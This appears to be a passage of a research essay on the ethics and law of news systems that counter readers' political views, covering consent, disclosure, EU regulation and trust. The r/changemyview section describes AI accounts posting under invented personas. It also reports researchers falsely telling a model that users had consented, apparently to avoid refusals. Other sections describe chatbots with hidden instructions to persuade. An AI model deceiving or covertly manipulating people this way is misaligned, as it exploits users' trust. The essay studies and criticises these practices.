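With an opt-out, the site turns the system on and lets the reader turn it off. Her silence might mean that she agrees, or that she has never found the setting. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a box ticked in advance is not valid consent. For the visible label, though, an opt-out probably justifies the change to her page, because she can see each added article, knows why it is there and can stop the next one. An opt-out doesn't justify building a profile of her politics before she has had a chance to object.

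With an opt-in, the software does nothing until the reader turns it on. This is the strongest ordinary form of consent, provided that the description of the setting covers both the profile of her and the articles she will be shown.

Asking every time works badly here, even though it looks more respectful still. A message reading "Show an article that disagrees with you?" gives a reader an easy way to avoid the other side, which is the habit she wanted help with. In the search experiments that covered some results with a warning and a button, more than half of participants never uncovered any. Repeated requests also wear people down. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in a 2025 case about Facebook and Instagram, a Dutch court found that making users choose a feed again whenever they opened the app "leads to choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

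### Does a past wish bind an annoyed reader?

A reader who wants to be challenged can instead agree once, in advance. Suppose that in January the immigration reader decides she has become too sure of herself. She turns on a setting called "Challenge me" and asks the site to leave it on for a year, whatever she says later. In October, upset about an arson attack on a refugee hostel, she finds an article arguing for lower immigration at the top of her page and tells the site to stop.

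The argument for ignoring a reader's request to cancel is that she expected to make it when she signed up. Odysseus told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders once he heard the Sirens. Some people with recurring psychiatric illnesses sign a Ulysses contract, which authorises treatment they expect to refuse during an episode. Bias usually feels like good judgement to the person who has it, so a reader who can cancel at the first irritation may cancel whenever the system starts to work.

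But the sailors were right to disregard Odysseus because the song had destroyed his judgement and would have killed him. In October the reader is angry but competent, and at worst she will read a one-sided page. Her annoyance may also be justified, because the articles may have been poor or she may have met the same argument forty times. She also knows more about the system than she did in January, when she had never used it.

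Derek Parfit described a harder case, in which a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit a large estate and wants to give it to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel bound to the young man even when the older man begs her to release him. Part of the reason to keep that promise is that the peasants need the land. No one has a similar need for the reader's promise to be kept, and the site, unlike the wife, may make money from the arrangement.

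Unlike a promise, consent gives the other person permission rather than a claim, and people can normally take permission back. So when she presses "off", the site should stop. Her January wish still matters when her behaviour is ambiguous. If she scrolls irritably past three opposing articles but leaves the setting alone, the site can reasonably keep going, because she told it to expect irritation. Without that wish, her irritation would be a reason to stop.

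A reader who wants a stronger commitment can set it up herself. Some people who waste time online install software that blocks certain sites and give a friend the password. She could lock in a browser extension that shows her opposing articles the same way, and then no company would be overruling her.

Her request in January also needs to make clear what she should be shown if the articles change her mind. If they persuade her that her country should admit fewer people, "Challenge me" would now require arguments for admitting more, while "Show me the case for lower immigration" would keep giving her arguments for what she already believes.

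### Who says yes?

If people have to opt in, most may not bother to consent. To test a chatbot that argued with its users, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) emailed 4.97 million registered voters in three American states and offered to pay those who took part (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). About one in 1,100 enrolled, and most of the others probably ignored the email. Those who joined were also unusual. Among the people who went on to the main experiment, 61 percent had voted in the 2022 election, compared with 45.5 percent of those invited, and 16 percent were registered Republicans, compared with 26 percent.

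The evidence partly supports Ahlstrom-Vij's argument that biased people won't bother with voluntary remedies. In the news-feed study by Boonprakong and colleagues, people less inclined to effortful thinking showed more confirmation bias, and they presumably also spend less time exploring a site's settings. But people with strong political beliefs also showed more confirmation bias, and they may be more willing than average to opt in to something political. Nobody seems to have compared the bias of readers who turn on a setting that counters their views with that of readers who don't.

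If few readers turn the system on, a site could ask each new reader a plain yes-or-no question, with neither answer preselected, before resorting to turning it on for everyone. The question would reach people who would never look for the setting, and those who said no would be making a deliberate choice.

### The r/changemyview experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. These posters ask to have their views challenged about as clearly as any reader could.

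Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI to challenge posters' views. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For some replies, a language model first read the poster's history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Language models then wrote sixteen possible replies, another model picked the best in a tournament, and an account posing as a person posted it after a random delay. This comes close to a working bias-aware system, but it didn't need to detect bias because the posters had announced their views.

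In the instructions for the guessing step, the researchers told the model that these users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The users had done neither, and the researchers presumably wrote this to stop the model from refusing.

The accounts also used invented identities. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found claims of a personal identity or experience in 43 percent of the 1,532 comments that moderators later released.

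The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The team told the moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April.

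The researchers defended their experiment on several grounds, according to Ho's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They said that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views, that the team had checked every comment for harm, and that its posts were a tiny part of the forum's traffic. Above all, they wrote that "an unaware setting was necessary", because people who have agreed to a persuasion study don't behave like the targets of a real manipulator.

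*Zurich Uni's secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors' opinions* quotes the moderators' reply that the forum was "a decidedly human space" whose members do not come "to be experimented upon". The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. The moderators had helped other researchers who asked first, but they would have turned this team down. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone.

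At first the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but declined to block publication because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. Then Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, and Swissinfo reports that they later apologized fully. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that the researchers were responsible. Its ethics committee said it would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

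People post on the forum to have their views challenged, which makes this a hard case, but I doubt that posting there amounts to consent. A boxer agrees to be hit, but an opponent who hides a weight in his glove still wrongs him. The posters asked for arguments under rules stating that the arguments would come from people, and they did not ask anyone to work out their ethnicity. The invented life stories made the deception worse, because on a subject like sexual assault the speaker's experience is part of the evidence, and a poster persuaded by a supposed survivor's testimony was relying on events that never happened.

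Comments that did not use an invented persona are easier to defend, because the poster wanted a good argument and may have received one. But people who had not asked for arguments also read those threads, and the forum's rules protected them too. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the issue went beyond deception to "willfully breaking the rules" of a community whose members trust each other because of those rules.

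The argument from necessity needs a more careful answer, since research ethics sometimes allows deception when a study is valuable enough. Velez and colleagues later showed how much researchers can learn with consent. Their consent form warned people that they might encounter persuasive information. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against each person's position on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants knew they were in a study, which the researchers list as a limitation, but they used the chatbot for ordinary purposes and didn't know what it was trying to change.

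Other studies withhold only one fact. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people consented to a conversation without learning whether their partner was human. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes telling participants afterwards who had been persuading them. Participants in the months-long experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X feeds had also agreed to install its browser extension. The Zurich team was right that none of these methods shows how a person with no suspicion at all would respond, but that gap seems too small to justify experimenting on thousands of strangers. A commercial site couldn't use the Zurich team's argument anyway unless it was doing research.

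### Political opinions and brain data in law

European law is strict about inferring opinions. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data "revealing" political opinions, with a short list of exceptions. For a news site, the most realistic exception is the reader's explicit consent. That consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. So a European site couldn't hold the immigration reader to her year-long request, at least where the request depends on a profile of her politics.

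The EU's Court of Justice has left little room for a site to argue that it stores only clicks and that a guess about a reader's politics isn't a fact about her. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, where officials had to publish declarations naming their partners, the court held that Article 9 can cover data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly, since a partner's name may reveal someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, it applied Article 9 to records of people's visits to websites and apps that reveal sensitive information. It added that the protection applies regardless of whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it, so a site needs consent even if its detector is wrong half the time.

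For consent to be voluntary under the 2023 judgment, users must be able to refuse data processing that the service doesn't need without giving up the service entirely, though the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version. A dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but courts should take its dominance into account.

Another exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". It might cover views on immigration that someone posts under her own name, but is much less likely to cover views that software has guessed from her posts about religion or sport. In 2024 the court held that Meta could not use other data about the sexual orientation of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, just because he had mentioned it at a public event.

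People mind having their political views guessed. Austria's postal service used an algorithm to estimate which parties people were likely to favour. One man sued because he was insulted by the party it linked him to. He said he felt exposed, although the company had not passed the guess on to anyone. In 2023 the court ruled that he could claim compensation only if he had suffered actual damage, but that the damage didn't have to be serious.

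Laws on brain data are newer and patchier. At least four American states have them:

| State | What the law protects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Data from the brain and other nerves, if used to identify someone | Consent |
| California (in force 2025) | Data from the brain and other nerves | A right to limit its use |
| Montana (in force 2025) | Data from the brain and other nerves, but not effects such as pupil dilation | Consent |
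| Connecticut (in force July 2026) | Data from the brain and spinal cord | Consent |

A headset that used EEG to detect agreement with news articles would probably need the wearer's consent in Connecticut. Colorado might not require it, because the headset would use the data to measure her opinion, not to identify her. Most state laws of this kind would not cover an eye tracker. Chile has gone further by protecting brain activity in its constitution. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data, even though he had accepted the company's terms.

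### The right to a feed without profiling

The law requires much less when a site changes what someone reads. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives readers the right to a feed that isn't based on profiling, but it applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and so not to an ordinary news site. The right is an opt-out, and a reader can't use it to refuse only the recommendations meant to correct her while keeping her other personalised ones.

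Even this right has been hard to use. In September 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram hid the unprofiled feed and kept switching people back to the profiled one. The Amsterdam District Court ruled in October that Meta must keep a user's choice of feed when she moves around the app or closes it, and must make the option easy to find. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The following March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) doubled the maximum penalty and upheld the rest of the ruling. By then Meta had changed its apps for most Dutch users.

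The ruling is provisional. Meta still disputes that it broke the law and has gone to the Dutch Supreme Court, according to Fabbri. In May 2026 the Irish media regulator opened two investigations into whether Facebook and Instagram manipulate people out of choosing the unprofiled feed. Meta could face a fine of up to 6 percent of its global turnover (Carolan, *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe*, 2026). The company denies any breach and in July asked a court to halt the investigations (The Irish Times, *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*, 2026). When Fabbri wrote later that month, the European Commission had still not issued guidance on how easy the choice must be. He wonders whether people will use the control once they have it.

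### Would consent remove the coercion?

Consent mostly can't solve the problem of actual coercion, though the words "without user consent" in Krämer and colleagues' worry about coercion suggest that it would. Suppose the social network that the immigration reader's refugee charity depends on asks her to agree to opposing articles before she can read her volunteers' messages. She will click "I agree" because she has no reasonable choice, so her agreement isn't voluntary. If she could easily refuse, the network wouldn't be coercing her.

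Consent does more to answer the other objections. If a reader has freely asked a site to challenge her, the site isn't overriding her authority over her own reading. Even the gate becomes harmless if she sets it up herself, much like setting her phone to block social media until she has been for a run.

Experiments could test whether consent would remove the feeling of coercion. Everyone in Velez and colleagues' study had consented to possible persuasion. Even so, people whose chatbot covertly argued with them rated it 0.13 points higher than the control group did, on a five-point scale, for seeming to try to persuade them. Sensing an attempt at persuasion is much milder than feeling coerced, and the study had no group that hadn't consented, so it can't show whether consent softened the reaction. But it suggests that people who have agreed to some pressure can still notice it, just as some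 psychiatric patients who entered hospital voluntarily felt coerced.

Asking for consent could even make readers feel more coerced. A reader who hasn't noticed silent reranking might first learn from the request that the site has been tracking her politics. A site that aimed only to reduce perceived coercion would then have a reason not to ask.

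## What would the system have to disclose, and would disclosure defeat it?

A site that asks a reader for consent has to tell her something about what it will do, and a site that never asks could still put a notice on her page. Either way, someone has to decide how much to reveal. "Transparency" can refer to at least six pieces of information, which for the immigration reader would be:

1. That the site adapts her page at all.
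2. What it inferred about her, such as that she wants more immigration.
3. What it changed in this item, such as moving an article from 45th place to first.
4. Its purpose, which might be to broaden her reading, to make the public less hostile or to keep subscribers.
5. Who chose the target. Somebody decided that thirty-four articles out of forty was too many, and what a better mix would be.
6. How to undo the change.

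Most notices would cover only some of these. Suppose the site that silently reranks her articles adds a line at the top of the page: "We sometimes reorder articles to bring you a wider range of views. Turn this off." Suppose the site that silently rewords them adds this one: "We used AI to adjust the language of this article. Show the original."

| What she could learn | Reranking notice | Rewording notice |
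|---|---|---|
| That the site adapts her page | Yes | Yes |
| What it inferred about her | No | No |
| What it changed in this item | No | Only by comparing the two versions |
| Its purpose | Vaguely | No |
| Who chose the target | No | No |
| How to undo it | Yes | Yes, for this article |

Both notices are true, but she would probably misunderstand them. "A wider range of views" sounds as if every reader gets the same mixture, but the site has moved articles she agrees with down her page and may have moved the same articles up her neighbour's. "Adjust the language" could mean the software shortened some sentences. She would have no reason to suspect that it tones down only the articles she agrees with.

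A fuller notice for reranking might read: "We moved this article from 45th place to 1st because 34 of the 40 articles you opened on immigration argued for more of it. Our editors want readers to see both sides. Undo." This is much better, but it leaves out the fact that 85 percent of the site's coverage argues the same way, which would make her reading look quite ordinary.

### Could she catch it herself?

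A site that publishes its policy may still need a notice on every article. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, distinguished "type interference transparency", where the public knows that someone uses a certain technique, from "token interference transparency", where people can detect each use of it. His example was a government that fights obesity by splicing subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. Even if the government announced the policy, viewers couldn't notice the individual pictures, so they couldn't check that it hadn't slipped in an advertisement for itself before an election.

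Bovens drafted a sign for a cafeteria that puts healthy snacks early in the line, explaining that people tend to take what they come to first, but he worried that the sign would weaken the nudge's effect. He thought a nudge might not need a sign if a watchful person could work out what its designer intended and blow the whistle if necessary.

Silent reranking probably fails even this weaker test. Anyone in the cafeteria can see that the carrots come before the cream puffs, but the immigration reader sees only her own page, and nothing on it shows that the top article would otherwise have been 45th. Comparing her page with her neighbour's wouldn't show this either, because their feeds differ for many other reasons. Silent rewording can be easier to detect, because if the same article appears in print, she can compare the two versions.

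Outside auditors have a better chance than readers of detecting covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that it has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could send the same prompts repeatedly and look for politicized answers. To catch a system that treats each reader differently, they would also have to pose as readers with different opinions. But Bovens thought ordinary people should be able to unmask manipulation themselves, partly to protect minorities who had voted against it.

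One reason to make a nudge detectable is to help people resist it. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that detecting a nudge and being able to resist it are weakly connected at best. A reader who always scans the whole list before choosing will resist reranking without knowing about it, while another may know about it and still click on the top article out of habit. If De Marco and Douglas are right, a notice gives a reader much less control than an off switch does.

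Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, classified nudges by whether they are transparent and by the kind of thinking they engage. They counted a nudge as transparent if the people it affects can reasonably be expected to see what it is for and how it works. Hansen later added that people should also be able to tell who is behind it. In the second classification, a type 1 nudge changes automatic behaviour, as when people eat less from a smaller plate. A type 2 nudge influences a deliberate choice. Colour-coded calorie labels are an example given in *What Is a Nudge?*, a teaching page on behavioural economics.

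| | Automatic behaviour (type 1) | Deliberate choice (type 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Reranking with a full notice | Visible label |
| Not transparent | Silent reranking | Silent rewording |

Silent rewording fits the last cell well, though it is not strictly a nudge. The reader may think hard about the article, but the software chose the words she is thinking about. A notice makes reranking transparent but doesn't change people's habit of clicking near the top, which is one reason to expect much of the effect of reranking to survive.

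### Do nudges work best in the dark?

Bovens suspected that techniques of this kind would fail if they were disclosed. They "work best in the dark", he wrote, because people tend to correct themselves once they understand what is moving them. Someone buying a car may add an expensive radio that she would never pay for if the dealer offered it the next day. If somebody points this out, she will usually try to be consistent, either by refusing the radio or by deciding that it is worth the price on any day. The immigration reader might react either way if she learned that she had opened an article because it was at the top.

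Psychologists and economists have since tested this many times, and most of the evidence goes against Bovens. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviewed experiments that compared a nudge alone with the same nudge plus a message explaining it. Most used defaults, options that take effect unless the person changes them. Among the studies of defaults with real consequences, only one found that disclosure weakened the nudge. In that study, by Gråd and colleagues, 62 percent of people gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity without the message, and 50 percent did with it. In several other studies, at least one version of the message made people more likely to go along with the default.

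Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 117 results from 23 publications and found that, if anything, disclosed nudges changed behaviour more than covert ones. The advantage is probably tiny. In an earlier draft, *'Fear of the Light'*, the team estimated it at 0.04 standard deviations, based on 114 results from almost 21,000 people, and did not consider this evidence of any effect. In the published analysis, the advantage appeared mainly in online studies and in nudges that change the structure of a decision, such as defaults.

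These results are reassuring about defaults but are weaker evidence about software that counters people's opinions. Of the 114 results in the draft, 103 concerned defaults and only two came from field experiments. The closest thing to silent reranking in Michaelsen's review is an experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, who listed products in order of carbon footprint. Telling people about the order did not change what they chose. But people who want to buy greener products may welcome the help, whereas the immigration reader may not want to read the case against her view.

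Disclosure may matter more when people don't share the designer's aim. In an experiment by Steffel and colleagues, people furnished an imaginary apartment with some options preselected. A message about the preselection led them to choose fewer luxury features, but not fewer environmentally friendly ones. This single result could be chance, but Michaelsen also suspects that the effect of disclosure depends on whether the nudge fits a person's values and interests.

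There are other reasons for caution about these experiments:

- Many participants didn't understand the messages. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about what they had just read. If a message leaves people no wiser, it can't show what happens when they know about a nudge. (Michaelsen does cite a few studies in which people who understood the nudge seemed to behave much like everyone else.)
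- The "covert" nudges weren't very covert. In one study, 71 percent of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out to them, and most of those recognised it as an attempt to influence them.
- Participants had reasons to please the researchers. The most common task was agreeing to answer extra survey questions for no pay, and one message told people that going along would guarantee that the researchers could meet their objectives. People recruited online also rely on researchers to approve their work. A reader owes a news site nothing of the kind.
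- The stakes were low. Few people will bother to resist a nudge that costs them a few cents.

Bovens's suspicion may therefore still be right for political reading. Rieger and colleagues' search experiments offer a little evidence against it, since a visible warning appeared to reduce clicks on agreeable results even when it didn't cover those results. But nobody seems to have tested the same reranking of opposing articles with and without a notice.

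*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label credited AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. But learning that a machine wrote a message is very different from learning that someone chose it because of your politics.

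### One point against twenty-one

Velez and colleagues' eight-week chatbot experiment in 2026 compared hidden and open persuasion. The researchers gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to a chatbot, then randomly divided them into three groups. One group got the covert arguments about universal basic income. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and members of one of these groups each had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot argued openly against their position.

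| | Covert argument | Open argument |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Now and then over eight weeks | One conversation in the final survey |
| Words naming basic income in a typical conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The figure of one percentage point could easily be zero, since its 95 percent interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

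The open chatbot's roughly twentyfold advantage in persuasion can't be attributed to openness alone, because the two groups differed in much more than secrecy. The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to encourage it. When the subject did come up, it was an aside in a conversation about something else. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved the people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, which is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

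Timing may also explain part of the difference. People who argued with the open chatbot answered the questions immediately afterwards, while many in the covert group had last heard about basic income weeks earlier. The covert chatbot had a larger effect, 0.099 standard deviations, among people whose conversations gave it an opening in the final 24 hours. Who fell into that group depended on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive.

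A smaller experiment within the same study comes closer to separating the effect of secrecy from that of attention. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had hidden instructions to present social media favourably, and for the rest it was instructed to give a balanced view. The slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income, though on a different subject. So a chatbot with hidden instructions can persuade people reasonably well if they are discussing the topic with it.

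These results don't isolate the effect of disclosure, which would have required another group that received the same asides about basic income with a notice explaining them. "Open" also meant only that the chatbot argued plainly enough for people to notice. Participants rated it far more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that talked about autumn, but people can notice persuasion without learning that the software chose its side to oppose theirs.

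The study does show that people can recognise an attempt to persuade them and still change their minds. A bias-aware chatbot could therefore openly offer to debate a reader, and the debate would probably have some effect if she accepted. But Velez and colleagues paid their participants, and in ordinary use many people might close the window instead. When the researchers replayed people's opening messages with the openly persuasive instructions, a model that predicts which answers users prefer scored the replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert ones.

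### Systems built to disclose

Some designers have made disclosure the main purpose of their tools. CobWeb, a fact-checking prototype by Das and colleagues, shows the user where it has placed her on a slider from "Liberal" to "Conservative." She sees the estimate change as she adjusts her ratings of news outlets, and in another mode she can move the slider herself.

Moving the slider corrects the label, but it also changes the reputation of every outlet by the distance she moved it multiplied by the outlet's political slant. If she moves it half a point towards the conservative end, an outlet with the most conservative score gains half a point of reputation and one with the most liberal score loses half a point. The tool uses these reputations when it estimates whether a claim is true. This lets her explore how someone with other views might judge the claim, but a reader who only wants to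 correct the tool's judgement of her politics will also change which claims it rates as true.

Ten people tested CobWeb, most of them probably graduate students. Eight found the slider useful for judging claims, and nine agreed with the tool's estimates when it displayed them. But when asked to predict the estimates themselves, only six got at least 60 percent right. Das and colleagues concluded that people tended to trust the system even when they didn't fully understand it, which is a problem for any display meant to help people check the software. The outlets were fictional, and in the example task the researchers told participants what political outlook to imagine, so the test doesn't show how people react when software labels their real politics.

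Chatbots could disclose more naturally, because they can discuss their inferences about users with them. *Bias in Conversational Search* (Gerritse, Hasibi and de Vries, 2020) describes two ways to do this. In the "user in control" approach, the software detects a possible bias and lets the user decide how varied the answers should be, perhaps with a slider. In the "reflective" approach, the software and the user point out each other's biases. If the user seems to be relying on fake news about Covid-19, the assistant mentions this and suggests an alternative. If the assistant has misjudged the user, they can see where the mistake came from and edit its record of their interests. This would help someone who had spent a week searching for arguments against immigration to help a friend with an essay.

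Gerritse and colleagues didn't test either approach on users. They expect people won't enjoy feeling judged or educated by an assistant, and suggest first testing this with a person secretly playing the part of the software.

Kang and colleagues' browser extension, Vigil, needs less disclosure because it infers nothing about the reader. It also explains each problem it finds, marks the rewrite and lets her undo it. But she can't tell whether a rewrite is fair unless she reads both versions, which she is much less likely to do in automatic mode.

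In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues designed a mock-up of an ordinary feed, similar to TikTok, and discussed it with 19 people. They say existing "Why you see this" notices give only broad categories and don't show how much each kind of data mattered. In their version, a coloured icon on every item shows which kind of data contributed most, such as age and location or past clicks, and roughly how much. Sliders let the user adjust the weight of each kind, and a diary links her actions to changes in her recommendations.

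These tools would help the immigration reader see that her clicks affected her feed. But an icon for "past clicks" would look the same whether the software used her clicks to find articles she would like or articles she would disagree with, so the icon would also need to show the purpose.

Records of a reader's susceptibility to bias are even more sensitive than records of political opinion. Boonprakong and colleagues, who would adapt interventions to this susceptibility, propose combining explanation, review and an option to opt out. Review matters because an explanation alone doesn't let a reader correct a mistaken profile, and if she can only opt out, she has to give up the help to avoid the mistake.

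A more modest option is to tell people what the software has inferred and change nothing else. *Exploring Potential Pathways to Address Bias and Ethics in IR*, a 2018 proposal about search engines, argues that education and awareness are much better than non-transparent changes to algorithms. A site could show the immigration reader how many of her articles were for and against, without reordering her page. Disclosure couldn't defeat this intervention, because showing her the count is all the software would do.

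### What a notice costs

Notices take effort to read, and short ones may take more effort than long ones. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as they read news articles that AI had edited or partly written. Everyone first read some articles without a notice. Then one group saw one-line notices about AI use, and another saw detailed notices explaining what the AI had done, who had checked the result and where to report errors.

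The group with one-line notices spent about 19 percent longer looking at the page than the group with detailed notices, even though the detailed notices had more text. The researchers think a short notice makes people wonder what the AI did, so they search the article for signs of it. Readers didn't rate the task as harder, though. Only 30 people, split between the two groups, provided usable eye-tracking data, so the difference could partly reflect who ended up in each group.

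Six of the 40 original participants overlooked or didn't read the notice in at least one session, despite instructions to read it. People at home would surely miss more than these participants did in a laboratory. Most participants preferred detailed notices, but six said such notices were too long and likely to be skipped, like cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a short notice that expands when clicked. For reranking, the short notice could say "Moved up to show you another side", and the expanded version could give the old position, the number of articles and the name of whoever set the threshold.

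Disclosing a guess about a reader's politics raises a different problem, because she may resent the guess, like the Austrian man who sued the postal service over its guess about him. A label on a phone screen could also reveal her politics to a colleague or relative sitting beside her. About a quarter of the notices saying that an article opposes her view would be wrong, given the error rates assumed earlier for guessing her side and the article's.

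A site can reduce this risk by limiting what it claims. She can check "You opened 34 articles for more immigration and 6 for less" against her own history, though the software may have classified a few articles wrongly. "You support more immigration" is a guess about her opinions, and "You are biased" is an accusation that the count doesn't support. CobWeb's designers also avoided the word. But a site that leaves it out of the notice while still acting on a judgement of bias is hiding part of its reason for intervening.

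### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must state the main parameters, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change those parameters. If there are several options for ordering a feed, users must be able to switch between them from the part of the page that displays the feed. The Act's rules have applied to the first group of very large platforms since August 2023 and to other platforms since 17 February 2024, although most small companies are exempt from this article.

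An ordinary news site that publishes its own journalists' work is outside Article 27, because the law defines online platforms as services that store and spread information for their users. A social network that promotes posts opposing each user's views would have to describe this in its terms if it was one of the most significant criteria for choosing what to show. If it affected only a few posts a day, the company could argue that it wasn't. Even a full description would only give users what Bovens called type interference transparency. The immigration reader could learn from the terms that the network does this, but the network wouldn't have to tell her that it had done it to her this morning. Article 27 doesn't cover silent rewording, because it deals only with which items people see and in what order.

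Article 50 of the AI Act covers some of that gap. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it applies. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for AI systems already on the market to start marking their output in machine-readable form, but its proposal did not postpone the duties to inform readers.) Three of its rules could matter here:

- Chatbots. Companies must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. They don't have to reveal that the chatbot has instructions to argue against the user.
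- Published text. Anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this. There is an exception if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.
- Machine-readable marks. Companies that provide text generators must mark their output so that software can detect it. They are exempt if the system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the meaning of the input.

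The rule on published text is the most relevant to silent rewording. Prajod and colleagues note that editorial processes usually fall outside the Act's transparency duties, and a newspaper whose editors check an AI-assisted article can normally rely on this exception. But it is hard to see how editors could review a separate version of every article for each reader. A site might claim that approving the software's instructions counts as editorial control, though it is unclear whether a court would agree. If the exception didn't apply, the site would have to disclose that AI had manipulated the text. It could do so with the short notice at the start of this section, which doesn't mention the reader's politics.

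Silent reranking produces no new text, so these rules don't apply to it. A site that tried to infer opinions from readers' faces or brain waves could be illegal even if it disclosed this, because Article 5 of the Act bans systems that use biometric data to categorise individuals and infer their political opinions.

So neither Article 27 nor Article 50 would require a company to tell a particular reader that it had changed her page to counter her views. Data protection law comes closer, because a European site generally needs her explicit consent to profile her political opinions, and that consent is valid only if she knows what she is agreeing to. She can also demand a copy of the personal data the site holds about her, which should include what it has inferred about her politics. That copy could reveal that the site had classified her as a supporter of immigration, but not necessarily which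 articles it had moved as a result, and she would have to suspect something before she asked for it.

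## Does countering readers' views cost the system their trust?

Krämer and colleagues worried that imposing views on readers could make them feel coerced, and that feeling coerced could make them lose trust in the site. But readers might not feel forced by an opposing article, or they might feel forced and still trust the site, as patients often trust a strict doctor.

### Trust and deserved trust

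They cite *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. The immigration reader is in that position, in a small way, every morning. She can't read everything, so she depends on the site to pick out what matters, and a bad choice would leave her misinformed.

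Lee and See care mostly about whether people's trust matches what the machine can do. They call it misuse when people rely on automation that can't do the job, and disuse when people reject automation that would have helped. In one case of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned. The crew trusted it too much to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

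By this standard, losing readers' trust is bad only if the system deserved that trust. A reader who stops believing labels that mark articles as opposing her view has made no mistake if the labels are often wrong. If they are accurate and she ignores them because they annoy her, that is disuse. A survey showing that trust fell wouldn't distinguish between these cases.

More trust isn't always better. In *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026) mention researchers who have raised people's trust in AI by exploiting anchoring, the tendency to lean on the first information one gets. A news site could do the same by showing new readers its best recommendations first, which would raise their trust without making the site more accurate. Pareek and colleagues warn that exploiting or correcting biases may reduce users'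 agency.

Lee and See's review gives the claim about coercion very little support, since it doesn't test what happens when software pushes opinions on people. Its most relevant idea is that trust in a machine depends partly on its purpose (why its designers built it and whether they mean the user well), as well as on how it works and how well it performs. A reader who feels pushed might decide that the site's designers are pursuing their own goals instead of hers. That is a reasonable extension of the theory, but it would still need to be tested.

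### How trust could fall

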